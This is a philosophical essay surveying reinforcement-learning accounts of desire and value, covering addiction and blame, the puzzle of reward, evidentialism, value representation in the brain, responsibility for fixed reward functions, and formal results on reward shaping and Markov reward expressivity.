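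Suppose an addict expects a reward of 6 from a dose but receives a reward of 2. Under the ordinary learning rule, the first dose would produce an error of 2 − 6 = −4, and with a learning rate of 0.5 his expectation would drop to 4. The second dose would lower it to 3, and he would soon expect little more than he got.

*Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation* (Noggle 2016) summarises Schroeder's explanation of why this doesn't happen. Ordinary rewards strengthen motivation less and less as they become familiar, but addictive drugs bypass this limit by triggering the release of dopamine directly. Suppose that, in the learning rule, the drug adds 4 to the error every time. Someone who expects nothing from his first dose has an error of 2 + 4 − 0 = 6, so his expectation rises to 3. It then rises to 4.5 and 5.25, and levels off at 6, where the error is 2 + 4 − 6 = 0, so he never learns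 that the drug is worth only 2.

Schroeder counts as a reward whatever contributes to the signal, but he defines desire by what a *normally operating* reward system treats as a reward. The extra 4 comes from the drug's chemistry and not from any representation of taking it, so it does not make the drug worth 6 to the user. Schroeder therefore concludes that people moved by their addictions "are moved by forces other than desires".

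### How much to blame an addict

Arpaly and Schroeder use this conclusion in an argument about blame. They think that people deserve blame for actions that express ill will, and that good and ill will consist in intrinsic desires. An addict wants his drug, but an abnormal force also pushes him to take it. Since only the desire reflects on him, he deserves less blame than someone who acts equally badly from desire alone.

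Suppose the addict steals from a friend to buy a dose, and a stamp collector steals from the same friend to buy a rare stamp. The collector expects a reward of 6 from the stamp and would receive 6.

| | Addict | Collector |
|---|---|---|
| Received reward | 2 | 6 |
| Expected reward | 6 | 6 |
| Force behind the theft | 6 | 6 |
| Strength of desire for Arpaly and Schroeder | 2 | 6 |
| Strength of desire for Pober | 6 | 6 |

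Suppose also that each man's concern for the friend pulls against the theft with a force of 5. If the addict's motivation had matched his desire, it would have had a force of only 2, and he would have left the money alone. The collector's theft shows that he wants the stamp more than he wants to spare his friend, but on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the addict's theft doesn't show that he wants the drug more than he wants to spare his.

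Pober's theory blocks the argument because it identifies desire with expected reward. On this theory, the addict's desire has a strength of 6 with no extra force, so both men steal because of equally strong desires. Pober doesn't conclude that addicts are fully to blame. He takes no position on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of responsibility, and thinks there are probably other reasons to blame addicts less.

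But Pober's reply depends on translating "wanting" as expected reward. For Berridge and Robinson, chronic drug use increases "wanting", the pull of the drug, which is not a prediction of reward. An addict could correctly predict a reward of 2 and still feel a pull of 6. Arpaly and Schroeder's argument would still work in that case, since the pull exceeds the reward received, but Pober's reply would fail. He defines the strength of a desire as expected reward, so the addict's desire would have a strength of 2, and the other 4 would come from something else. To block the argument, he has to show that drugs inflate expected reward itself.

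Some older studies of brain stimulation make this harder for Pober. *Liking versus Wanting* describes people who had a button that sent brief electrical pulses to areas near the striatum. They pressed it almost continually, sometimes ignoring everything else, but showed little sign of enjoyment. They mostly reported an urge to press again, without expecting any pleasure from it. Pober can answer that the reward system's expectations are not conscious beliefs, so a person may not know about them. Yet Schroeder, whose account of the system Pober largely shares, thinks that a rise in expected reward normally shows up as a rise in pleasure, which these people apparently did not feel.

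Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, can accept that the addict's urge is a desire, but they say that the desire for the drug "takes on a life of its own". Holton illustrates the abnormality with a garlic peeler. Someone who wants one normally stops wanting it on learning that it doesn't work, whereas an addict can go on wanting a drug that he knows no longer pleases him. Holton and Berridge still think the addict may have some control over what he does. People can't do much to change what they see, but they can often decide how to act on it, and the same may be true of the urges that the dopamine system produces.

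Strength alone would not make such a desire compulsive. Noggle points out that his desire for doughnuts is often stronger than it should be, but nobody would call his eating them compulsive. An addict with a stash of heroin can usually wait to use it while a police officer is nearby. In studies of addicted pilots and doctors who would lose their jobs if they failed a drug test, 80 to 90% stayed off drugs. Noggle is more interested in the remaining 10 to 20%, who risked careers they had spent years building.

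Noggle suggests that addicts' desires are unusually persistent. If you learn that all the doughnuts have rat droppings in them, you don't have to resist eating one, because the temptation disappears. Noggle thinks people have a mechanism that removes most motivations to do something disastrous or disgusting. An addict's motivation can survive the knowledge that acting on it will ruin him, so he has to keep resisting it, which gets harder the longer he does it. Gibson (2024), in *The Science and Moral Psychology of Addiction*, goes further and argues that addiction involves a kind of motivational state found nowhere else, along with distorted thinking.

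Even if Pober is right that the two thieves' desires are equally strong, their motivations would differ in persistence. If the collector finds out that the stamp is a forgery, he will probably lose his motivation to steal for it. The addict may learn that the drug will give him no pleasure and that he will lose his friend over it, and still feel the same pull. He plans the theft using what he knows about its results, as Heyes and Dickinson's knowledge criterion requires, but he keeps his goal almost regardless of what he now thinks it is worth. This is a reason to blame him less, whether or not the pull is a desire.

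## What "reward" and "value" stand for in models of human agency

The standard reinforcement learning model uses one number, the reward, both to train an agent and as the thing the agent aims at. Yet an addict may pursue a drug much harder than the reward he gets from it would warrant. At UMass Amherst's First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium in May 2026, de Font-Reaulx asked what in a human being could serve both purposes. A teaching signal should be simple enough for the brain to produce innately, but people ultimately try to achieve things as complicated as fairness or a mathematical proof. De Font-Reaulx calls this the puzzle of reward.

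This puzzle restates the dispute about desire in terms of the model. Reinforcement-based theorists start from the teaching signal and control-based theorists from the aim. Both may hope to find one thing that plays both roles, but de Font-Reaulx thinks they will fail.

### Reward as an innate signal

Nativists identify reward with the signals that food, sex and bodily harm trigger without learning. Other things get their value by predicting these signals, as a $20 note does. De Font-Reaulx finds this view implicit in much of neuroscience. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), mention that some researchers even call dopamine cells the "reward retina", as if they sensed reward the way eyes sense light. *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the brain's reward system as a special part of the environment, whose output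 the learning system tries to maximise.

An innate reward signal is simple enough to drive learning, but it would be an odd goal for action. If it were our goal, a woman who sits up all night with a sick child would be doing so only because her brain predicts that such signals will follow. Philosophers have long made the same objection to psychological hedonism, the theory that people pursue everything else for the sake of pleasure.

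A nativist can add to the list of innate rewards. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children help others and seek closeness in every culture researchers have examined, and that they are often curious about things that bring them no other benefit. Love and science might then be innately rewarding. But this doesn't fully answer the complaint. If reward is the signal, the mother still wants her child's recovery as a means to the signal it will set off.

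Wireheading makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose an ordinary good day produces reward signals that add up to 10, and a button wired to the brain produces 100. If people aim at the signal, the best possible life would be spent pressing the button. Yet people regard even much milder behaviour, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and can resist it when they think about it.

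One reply is that agents rarely consult the reward function when they plan. *Reward Function Design* notes that many artificial agents judge complex plans with a learned value function, which only approximates the true reward. Someone who has never pressed the button may not have learned to assign a high value to pressing it, so she isn't tempted. This explains why people don't seek out such buttons, but it implies that they hold back out of ignorance and would press if their value functions were accurate.

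Schroeder has a better reply to the wireheading objection. He and Arpaly call the juice the reward, so on their theory a person wants juice, not an event in her midbrain. The objection works only against nativists who treat the signal as the agent's goal. Other nativists can hold that the signal drives learning, but they still have to say what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Reward as the achievement of a goal

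On the goal-based view, an outcome is rewarding because it achieves something the person wants for its own sake, and she may have learned to want it. Juechems and Summerfield reach this view by asking where rewards come from in nature. A video game awards points, but nothing outside an animal assigns a value to the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace. The animal has to work out the value of these sensations itself. Evolution may have fixed how hunger affects a hamburger's value, but it is harder to believe that it fixed the hamburger's value to a committed vegetarian, or to someone who is nervous before an exam.

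Juechems and Summerfield propose that people have *setpoints*, or desired states, along many dimensions, and that reward is a reduction in the distance between where a person is and where she wants to be. Suppose a woman's setpoint is 10 for water and 10 for food, and she is now at 4 and 8. Her straight-line distance from the setpoint is √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3. A drink that raises her water to 5 cuts the distance to about 5.4, a reward of about 0.9. A snack that raises her food to 9 instead cuts it only to about 6.1, a reward of about 0.2. If her water were already at 9 and her food still at 8, the same drink would give a reward of only about 0.2. Juechems and Summerfield think people learn further setpoints, for things such as financial security and moral worth, and try to keep all of them in balance.

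Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, collect evidence that goals change what people find rewarding. A marathon runner's satisfaction depends on the time she set out to beat. People can treat a new and meaningless outcome as a success, and learn from it at once, if it fits their goal. When people choose among several items, they decide faster if the items are good and they have been asked to pick the best, but more slowly if the items are good and they have been asked to pick the worst.

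These findings fit the goal-based view, but many of the goals come from the experimenter. Rigoli points out that a volunteer who follows instructions to read words and ignore their colours may not care about reading them. She may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the researcher. Her success would then be rewarding as a means to one of these ends, which nativists can accept.

de Font-Reaulx's main objection is a regress. If people acquire their ultimate goals by learning, something must determine which goals are worth acquiring, and ultimate goals were supposed to do that. Molinaro and Collins treat the choice of a goal as one more choice based on value, and admit that the theory "can become somewhat circular", though they think the circularity might help explain habits and addiction. They also tie the value of some goals to innate setpoints. A student may decide to become a doctor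 partly because of the salary and the comforts it will buy. That stops the regress, but it turns medicine into a means to comfort, so a goal-based theorist who relies on it inherits the complaint about the mother and her child.

However, the regress assumes that people acquire goals through a process that is itself aimed at something, and they might not. Rigoli describes *imitative incentive learning*, in which one individual adopts the goals that another pursues. A girl might come to care about chess because her sister does, without her brain having calculated that caring about chess would serve some further goal. Imitation could give people goals without aiming at anything, as evolution did when it gave animals their first goals.

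Ultimate goals also differ from calories in how an agent could learn from them. De Font-Reaulx's example is the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician can prove it at most once, perhaps at the end of her career, so she can't learn from that success along the way. Juechems and Summerfield could answer that she is rewarded each time she gets closer. But judging how close she is takes all her mathematical skill, and her brain would have to make that judgement before it had a signal to learn from.

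Their account also has a version of wireheading. A woman can shorten the distance to her setpoint by earning more money or by ceasing to want it. If only the distance matters, giving up every ambition would be the easiest way to gain reward. They could reply that she judges this prospect by her current setpoints, so it looks like failure. That is a sensible answer, but it means she aims to be financially secure rather than to reduce a distance.

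### Reward signals as evidence

de Font-Reaulx's own view, *evidentialism*, gives the two jobs to different things. Reward signals are simple and innate, and they teach. What they teach about is a hidden quantity that he calls *basic value*, which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. He compares this with seeing. Light from a tree changes the pattern on a person's retina, and her brain uses the pattern to estimate how far away the tree is. The estimate is about the tree's distance and not about her retina.

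In the formal model, each step is a move from one state to another by a given action, and a hidden parameter θ fixes the step's basic value u. The agent never observes θ, but after each step it receives an observation whose probability depends on θ, and it uses Bayes' rule to revise its beliefs about θ. It then estimates the value of an action by averaging over the possibilities.

Suppose a woman's brain gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that eating a doughnut has a basic value of 1 (good) and that it has a basic value of −1 (bad). She takes a bite, and the sweetness is twice as likely if doughnuts are good. The probability that they are good rises to 2/3, so her estimate of their basic value is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. Then she reads "600 calories" on the box, which is three times as likely if they are bad. The probability that they are good drops to 0.4 and the estimate to −0.2, so the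 label has changed what she wants without another bite, and she puts the doughnut down.

Instead of using Bayes' rule, the agent can put the signal into the ordinary learning rule in place of *r*. With a separate estimate for every state, it will still arrive at the right values if the signal is *conditionally unbiased*, meaning that the signals for each kind of step average out to its basic value. If coffee has a basic value of 1 and the signal is 0.6 on half of all occasions and 1.4 on the rest, the errors cancel over time. If basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar, the errors don't cancel, and more experience won't correct the estimates. The standard model is the special case in which the signal always equals the basic value.

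Evidentialism gives a natural answer to wireheading. Someone who wants her life to go well gains nothing by faking the signal that it is going well, just as holding a match under the thermometer wouldn't help her find out whether her house is warm. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward signal to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. The ordinary learning rule can't discount signals in this way, so an agent that relied on it alone would raise its value for the button that produces the signal after every press. On this view, people can avoid this mistake because they can reason about where a signal came from.

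It is less clear what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He denies that he needs objective facts about what is good. His example is Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy.

But Kurt's *estimate* of holiness regulates his motivation. If there is no holiness, the estimate has nothing to be right about, and a signal can't be biased or unbiased about it. The doughnut case has the same problem. To say that a sugar signal misleads the woman, de Font-Reaulx needs some fact that makes healthy eating, rather than sweetness, her mind's target. He leaves open whether anything in the world makes such estimates accurate. Without an answer, he can explain why Kurt would refuse a pill that made him feel holy, since Kurt would regard the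 feeling as misleading, but not yet what it would be for Kurt to learn successfully.

The view would also change how we classify desires. De Font-Reaulx concludes that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivational state aims to track expected basic value. The mother's desire for her child to recover would be an estimate of how much basic value the recovery has. This locates desire in an expectation, as Pober does, and means that a desire can be mistaken about its object. The recovery would also not be a means, provided that it has basic value itself and doesn't merely lead to something that does.

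### Values in the way an agent divides its options

These accounts all locate what a person cares about in some quantity, either a reward or an estimate. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that they leave out the values present in how a person divides up her options. Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept its laws. She is now an atheist and sees nothing wrong with mixing meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "should I have meat or dairy?", and she still divides her days at sunset. Aronowitz thinks that Masha partly retains her old values in these divisions.

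In a reinforcement learning model, the agent's set of states and actions is its *state space*, and the agent can assign values only to things that are distinct in that space. If Masha sorts lunches into meat and dairy, she will have a value for each but no value for spicy food. Someone with the same tastes who sorted lunches by spiciness might choose a different lunch.

A designer building a robot to walk through hedge mazes would choose its map to suit its rewards, so the map would only reflect those rewards. A human's map, or state space, has other sources too. Aronowitz cites a study in which people watched films and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press when someone changed direction, which is also where French tends to use a new verb. This is good evidence that people's divisions don't come only from what they currently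 find rewarding, but it doesn't show that the divisions are values, since we wouldn't conclude from it that French speakers care more about changes of direction.

The argument that desires are values rests more on cases like Hamza's. He always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he chooses double panes over single because they kill slightly fewer birds, say an average of 5 a year instead of 6. He knows that a visible coating matters far more, with perhaps 1 death a year instead of 10, but he doesn't think to compare coated windows with uncoated ones. If he regularly fails to think in terms that matter to birds, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about them. One could also say that he cares about birds but plans badly. That seems the better description after a single purchase, but less so after years of never asking the relevant question. Scanlon, who explains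 desire partly by what a person attends to, would probably agree with Aronowitz.

Aronowitz's proposal also suggests how people might improve their values. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends so much time with a brother who does that he begins to sort gardens and windows as his brother would. Aronowitz holds that he then has a reason to start caring, because it is better to have values that fit together. She isn't sure this verdict is intuitive. Zaid could also restore the fit just as well by dropping his brother's way of sorting things.

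### Whether the brain represents value

de Font-Reaulx takes it as fairly well established that minds carry simple representations of expected value, which steer behaviour. This is *valuationism*, which Sripada set out in a 2025 paper, *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture*. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) summarises it as the view that people consult such representations at each decision, and that their intentions explain little.

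In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) defends the closely related claim that people compare very different options on a single scale. In brain-imaging studies, activity in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex rises with the expected worth of money, food, attractive faces and moral outcomes. This activity also predicts the rate at which people trade one good for another. Sripada also argues that a single scale requires less storage and updating. For ten goods, a brain that stored each trade-off separately would need 45 of them and would have to revise nine whenever the value of one good changed, while a brain that used a single scale would need only ten numbers.

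Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), doubt that the brain usually chooses by computing values. By "value" they mean the worth of a single item on a common scale, which is closer to what reinforcement learning calls reward than to what it calls value. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car can take the orange without putting a number on either. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of numbers can produce that pattern. Brain activity that rises with value may instead reflect attention or readiness to move. Economists often treat value as a useful fiction, and Hayden and Niv cite Milton Friedman's comparison with a billiards player who shoots as if he had mastered geometry.

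They also point to shortcuts such as the *priority heuristic*, in which a person compares options on the most important dimension, picks a winner if there is a clear one, and otherwise moves on to the next dimension. Sripada replies that people use value to decide which shortcut to take. In experiments by Kool and colleagues, people planned more when accuracy earned them more, but only in tasks where planning improved accuracy. This is good evidence that people weigh up methods of choosing, but it does not refute Hayden and Niv's point about the options, as Sripada largely concedes. A man who buys the safest car without comparing anything else may never have formed an overall value for any of the cars.

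Commitments can also keep an option from being valued. *Beyond Deliberation* argues that a standing intention filters out conflicting options before the person works out their value. A woman set on becoming a surgeon may not consider a job in publishing, even if she would have valued it highly. Sripada could say that she adopted the intention because of its value, as she might adopt a shortcut. But value would then explain only why she has the filter, not why each option is excluded.

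Hayden and Niv's alternative is that brains learn policies directly. *Policy-gradient* methods do this by making an action more likely after it has gone well and less likely after it has gone badly, and they store no values for use in choosing. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that such methods still need value in order to learn. The central theorem is:

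gradient of J = average of [Q(s, a) × gradient of log π(a | s)]

Here J is the policy's expected total reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action *a* in state *s*. The second factor gives the direction in which to adjust the policy to make that action more likely. The first, Q(s, a), is the value of the action, and determines the size of the adjustment and whether it makes the action more or less likely.

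Suppose grinding coffee beans has a reward of −1 because it is tedious, and drinking the coffee has a reward of 5. Without discounting, the rewards that follow from grinding add up to a value of 4, so the agent becomes more likely to grind. If it learned only from the immediate reward of −1, it would stop grinding and never get the coffee. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that people overlook this difference between reward and value because so many experiments use a single choice followed at once by its reward, which makes the two the same.

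The agent in this example calculates a value by adding up its rewards at the end of an episode, uses it to adjust its policy, and then discards it. Some less common versions don't calculate this total and instead keep a running trace of recent states and actions, though one could work out values from the trace.

Sripada makes a similar argument and concludes that every reinforcement learning method uses a common currency, either when choosing or only when learning. That is true of the methods in common use, but whether an agent uses the currency when choosing matters greatly for a theory of desire. As the policy-gradient agent reaches for the grinder, nothing in it represents how good coffee is. Schroeder can still say that it wants coffee, because coffee drives its learning. Pober can't, because his theory requires an expectation of reward before the coffee arrives. A control-based theorist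 who follows Heyes and Dickinson can't either, because if coffee became worthless, the agent would keep grinding until it had learned from the result.

Fox and Loewenstein think researchers should argue less about methods and more about the assumption that animals maximise expected, discounted reward. Value in the usual sense exists only if certain conditions hold, such as indifference to risk, and animals often violate them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward function can't express goals that an agent regards as incomparable. An animal could violate these conditions and still want things, so having desires can't depend on having values of exactly this kind.

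### Responsibility for a reward function one did not choose

At the same symposium, Sripada argued that if people are reinforcement learning agents, nobody is truly responsible for what they do. Either a designer or biology fixes an agent's reward function before it learns anything. Suppose the function assigns 10 to cheese and 0 to grapes. If the agent's value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can't choose grapes over cheese, though it may get grapes by accident or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. Under the same conditions, an agent whose reward function favours cruelty over kindness can't choose kindness over cruelty. It also can't learn a better reward function, so Sripada finds it intuitive that the agent isn't to blame for being cruel.

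Sripada considers several attempts to rescue responsibility:

- Making the agent's world larger and more complicated leaves the reward function as it was.
- Adding randomness makes the agent less predictable but gives it no more control.
- Letting the agent choose among reward functions requires a higher-order reward function to choose by, and that one is fixed.
- Rewarding the agent for doing "whatever morality requires" helps only an agent that starts with that aim. Another might start with "whatever your selfish interests require", and a sound moral argument would not move it.

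He also rejects a comparison between reward functions and opinions. According to this comparison, agents with different reward functions could converge on good aims, just as people who start with different opinions can converge on the truth given enough evidence. He argues that opinions correspond instead to value estimates, which change with learning. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which learning corrects opinions, and that standard stays fixed.

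Arpaly and Schroeder, who blame people for ill will and identify ill will with intrinsic desires, would draw the opposite conclusion. For them, an agent that knowingly chooses cruelty because cruelty rewards it would clearly show ill will, wherever its reward function came from. Sripada needs to explain why a fixed reward function excuses the agent. The obvious reason is that the agent didn't choose the function, but this is close to Galen Strawson's argument that nobody is responsible for an action without being responsible for the preferences behind it. Sripada says his argument doesn't depend on that claim.

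Sripada's premise that an agent can't learn its reward function is true in the sense that whatever measures success in a learning process can't be a result of that process. But experience can still change the reward function, as he himself describes. For example, a boy in Detroit enjoys his father's company and displays of athletic skill, and in time the Detroit Lions football team becomes a source of reward signals in its own right. Sripada calls this *attachment*. By a "prespecified" reward function he really means an innate basis that directs which attachments a person forms.

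With this amendment, the cruel agent is harder to imagine. The same innate basis might lead one child to care about a football team and another about a choir, so it might also lead one toward kindness and another toward cruelty, depending on the company they keep. Biology would then not determine which child became cruel. Sripada can reply that neither child controlled the company he kept. That seems right, but this point about upbringing and luck would apply equally to agents that don't learn from reward.

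Sripada's more careful claim is that no *rational* process of learning about value can change the reward function. Attachment and imitation may not count as rational, and the rats that worked for a cue after the sugar paired with it had lost its worth are weak evidence against the claim, because a stored value could explain what they did. Zaid's case is a more serious challenge. If Aronowitz is right, Zaid acquires a way of seeing the world from his brother and then has a reason to change what he finds rewarding, without consulting any higher-order reward. Sripada would have to deny that a demand for coherence can motivate an agent whose reward function doesn't already favour coherence.

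Evidentialism leads to a different reply, that the cruel agent may have misleading signals about basic value. Better evidence could then correct the agent, so its reward signals don't fix what it can knowingly do. But de Font-Reaulx holds that basic value itself never changes, and this account doesn't rule out an agent whose basic value lies in cruelty. Sripada's argument would apply to such an agent at the level of basic value.

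## Mathematical results on reward signals and goals

In his argument about the cruel agent, Sripada assumes that an agent has one particular reward function. That could be true in two ways. An observer might find a reward function that describes the agent's preferences, so that the agent acts as if it were maximising total reward. Or the agent might contain a signal that drives its learning, and the reward function would describe what triggers that signal. The description of preferences may be enough for a control-based theorist, but Schroeder's theory requires the signal. Several mathematical results show how much the two can differ.

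### Different rewards, the same behaviour

An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find it by chance. Engineers therefore sometimes add rewards for making progress, a technique called *reward shaping*. Suppose an agent can go from home to the street and from the street to a café, where it gets a reward of 1 and the trip ends. With *g* = 0.9, the trip is worth 0.9 from home. An engineer then adds a bonus of 0.5 for every arrival in the street. Going straight to the café is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, but pacing between home and the street forever is worth about 2.6, so under the best policy the agent never reaches the café. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a real case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle went round in circles because of badly chosen extra rewards.

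In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The engineer gives each state *s* a number F(s), its *potential*, and adds *g*F(s′) − F(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the street has a potential of 0.5, and home and the café each have a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Added reward | New reward |
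|---|---|---|---|
| Home to street | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Street to café | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Street back to home | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |

The trip from home to the café is now worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, as before. Going out and straight back is worth 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by pacing. When the agent leaves a state with a high potential, it loses what it gained by reaching it. This lowers the value of every action in the street by 0.5, so the best action does not change.

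The proof assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and that the agent maximises its discounted total reward. If a trip can end, the potential must be 0 where it ends. Ng and colleagues showed that the only other kind of change that leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment is multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

Suppose Ana and Bea both know the way to the café and plan well. Ana has the original rewards and Bea has the new ones. Both walk to the café, but only Bea gets a positive signal when she steps into the street. On Schroeder's theory, Bea, unlike Ana, wants to be in the street for its own sake, almost as much as she wants to be in the café. On a simple control-based account, they want the same thing because they are disposed to act in the same ways.

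Outcome devaluation wouldn't distinguish Ana from Bea. If coffee becomes worthless to both, Bea's reward for entering the café drops from 0.5 to −0.5. The trip is then worth 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 to her, as it is to Ana. Schroeder could say that Bea wants to be in the street and is equally averse to leaving it, so the two attitudes cancel out in every plan. That is consistent, but such a desire could never change which action was best for her.

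Watching the women learn might not help either. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that gets the added rewards with one that doesn't but whose initial value estimates are higher by the potential of each state. Suppose Bea's estimates all start at 0, while Ana starts out expecting 0.5 from the street and 0 from home. On the first trip, their prediction errors are:

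| Move | Ana's error | Bea's error |
|---|---|---|
| Home to street | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.45 |
| Street to café | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 0.5 |

Wiewiora proved that the errors stay equal as long as the two learners have the same experiences. The learners also choose each action with the same probability if the probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions, as they do in almost all common methods. A neuroscientist who recorded only the errors could not tell Ana from Bea. Stepping into the street produces the same error in both, but in Bea it comes from a reward and in Ana from an optimistic expectation.

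Schroeder can accept this, because he identifies desire with what contributes to the signal. He would then have to trace the signal back to its source to learn what either woman wants. Pober should give the opposite verdict about the first trip, because only Ana expects anything good from the street.

If both women had started with the same estimates, they might have learned differently. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress that the usefulness of shaping depends on the learner's initial values as well as its other rewards. An observer who knew the initial values might therefore learn something about the rewards from how the learner explores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward function would leave various kinds of evidence about it unchanged. Shaping, for example, does not change the choices of a fully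 trained agent.

### Rewards that teach a limited learner

Ana and Bea have different rewards but the same best policy. An engineer can also improve an agent's performance by giving it rewards that differ from the engineer's own goal. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines an *optimal reward function* as the one that leads a given learner to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. Fitness is any measure of how well the learner's life went, such as reproductive success or a designer's score, and the learner doesn't have to receive it as a signal.

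In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger, and each step on which it was not hungry added 1 to its fitness. Drinking itself added nothing, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. The food and water changed corners from one lifetime to the next, so each animal had to learn where to go.

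Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst. The best gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal thus lost an extra 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on eating alone included a penalty for thirst. But if the penalty was too large, the animals drank too much and ate too little.

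A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was in boxes, and the animal had to eat it immediately after opening one. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps, so the animal could not gain fitness during that time. The best reward function still made a half-open box less unpleasant for a hungry animal than a closed one. The animals learned to open boxes while they were empty, so they already knew how when food appeared.

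These results depend on the learner's limits. An animal that could work out the best policy at once would need no reward except fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis likewise argue in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that the designer of a limited artificial agent can benefit from giving it a goal different from the designer's own.

Even in a world with water but no food, the thirsty animal's best policy would be to drink, because its reward is higher when it is only hungry than when it is also thirsty. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that it drinks only as a means to eating. Schroeder and a control-based theorist can agree that it wants to avoid thirst for its own sake. Evolution may have favoured that desire because drinking makes eating possible, but that would explain only how the desire arose.

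The same reasoning counts against Schroeder's view of appetite, since a system that evolved because it keeps blood sugar steady might do so by making eating rewarding in itself.

### Tasks that no simple reward can express

Singh and colleagues began with a measure of success and searched for a reward function that would teach an agent to achieve it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider a designer who tries to convey a task to a learner through rewards. The designer may use only *Markov* reward functions, the usual kind, in which the reward depends on the current step and not on anything earlier. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward function can convey.

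Suppose Alice wants Bob to have one tea and one coffee each day, at breakfast and lunch, in either order. The reward for a drink can depend on the drink and the meal, but not on what Bob had earlier. If "tea, then coffee" is optimal, coffee at lunch must earn at least as much reward as tea at lunch. If "coffee, then tea" is also optimal, the reverse must hold too. So the two drinks earn the same reward at lunch and, by similar reasoning, at breakfast. Two teas must then earn as much reward as one of each, even though Alice wants Bob to have one of each.

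Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion was higher when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

The problem with the drinks is solved if the state at lunch includes what Bob had at breakfast, because the reward can then depend on whether he is repeating himself. The result is no objection to Schroeder, since a human brain can represent the past, and having something different from this morning could itself produce a reward signal. But it does show that an observer can fail to describe someone's aim by choosing the wrong list of states.

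Another of their examples involves a state that Bob never reaches. Alice may care what he would do there, but no reward he actually receives can depend on it. People have similar aims. For example, a woman may want to be someone who would return a lost wallet, even if she never finds one. Her aim concerns her dispositions, so a sum of rewards for what happens to her would leave it out.

Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that works in both. An observer might then need one function to describe a woman's aim at home and another to describe the same aim at work. Since her standing desire is the same in both places, it cannot be identical with either function.

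### Conditions for the reward hypothesis

According to the reward hypothesis, any goal can be expressed as maximising expected total reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories (sequences of observations and actions) and among gambles that lead to different histories. They count one policy as better than another if, from some point onward, the histories it is likely to produce are always preferable. Their rewards are Markov, and their discount factor can depend on what happens at each step.

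They proved that a reward function of this kind can represent someone's preferences if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires of a woman choosing drinks |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two drinks, she prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If she prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice, she prefers coffee to juice |
| Independence | If she prefers coffee to tea, she prefers a coin toss between coffee and juice to one between tea and juice |
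| Continuity | If tea is between coffee and juice in her ranking, some gamble between coffee and juice is exactly as good to her as tea |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two drinks multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on the event |

Only the last condition is new. Suppose coffee is worth 10 to the woman and tea 6, and she has to take a bus to get either. If the ride has a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, then riding to coffee is worth −1 + 9 = 8, and riding to tea is worth −1 + 5.4 = 4.4. The gap shrinks from 4 to 3.6, but she still prefers coffee. If the ride made her prefer tea, she would violate the condition. Alice's preferences about Bob's drinks do violate it, because a tea at breakfast makes coffee better at lunch, and a coffee at breakfast makes tea better.

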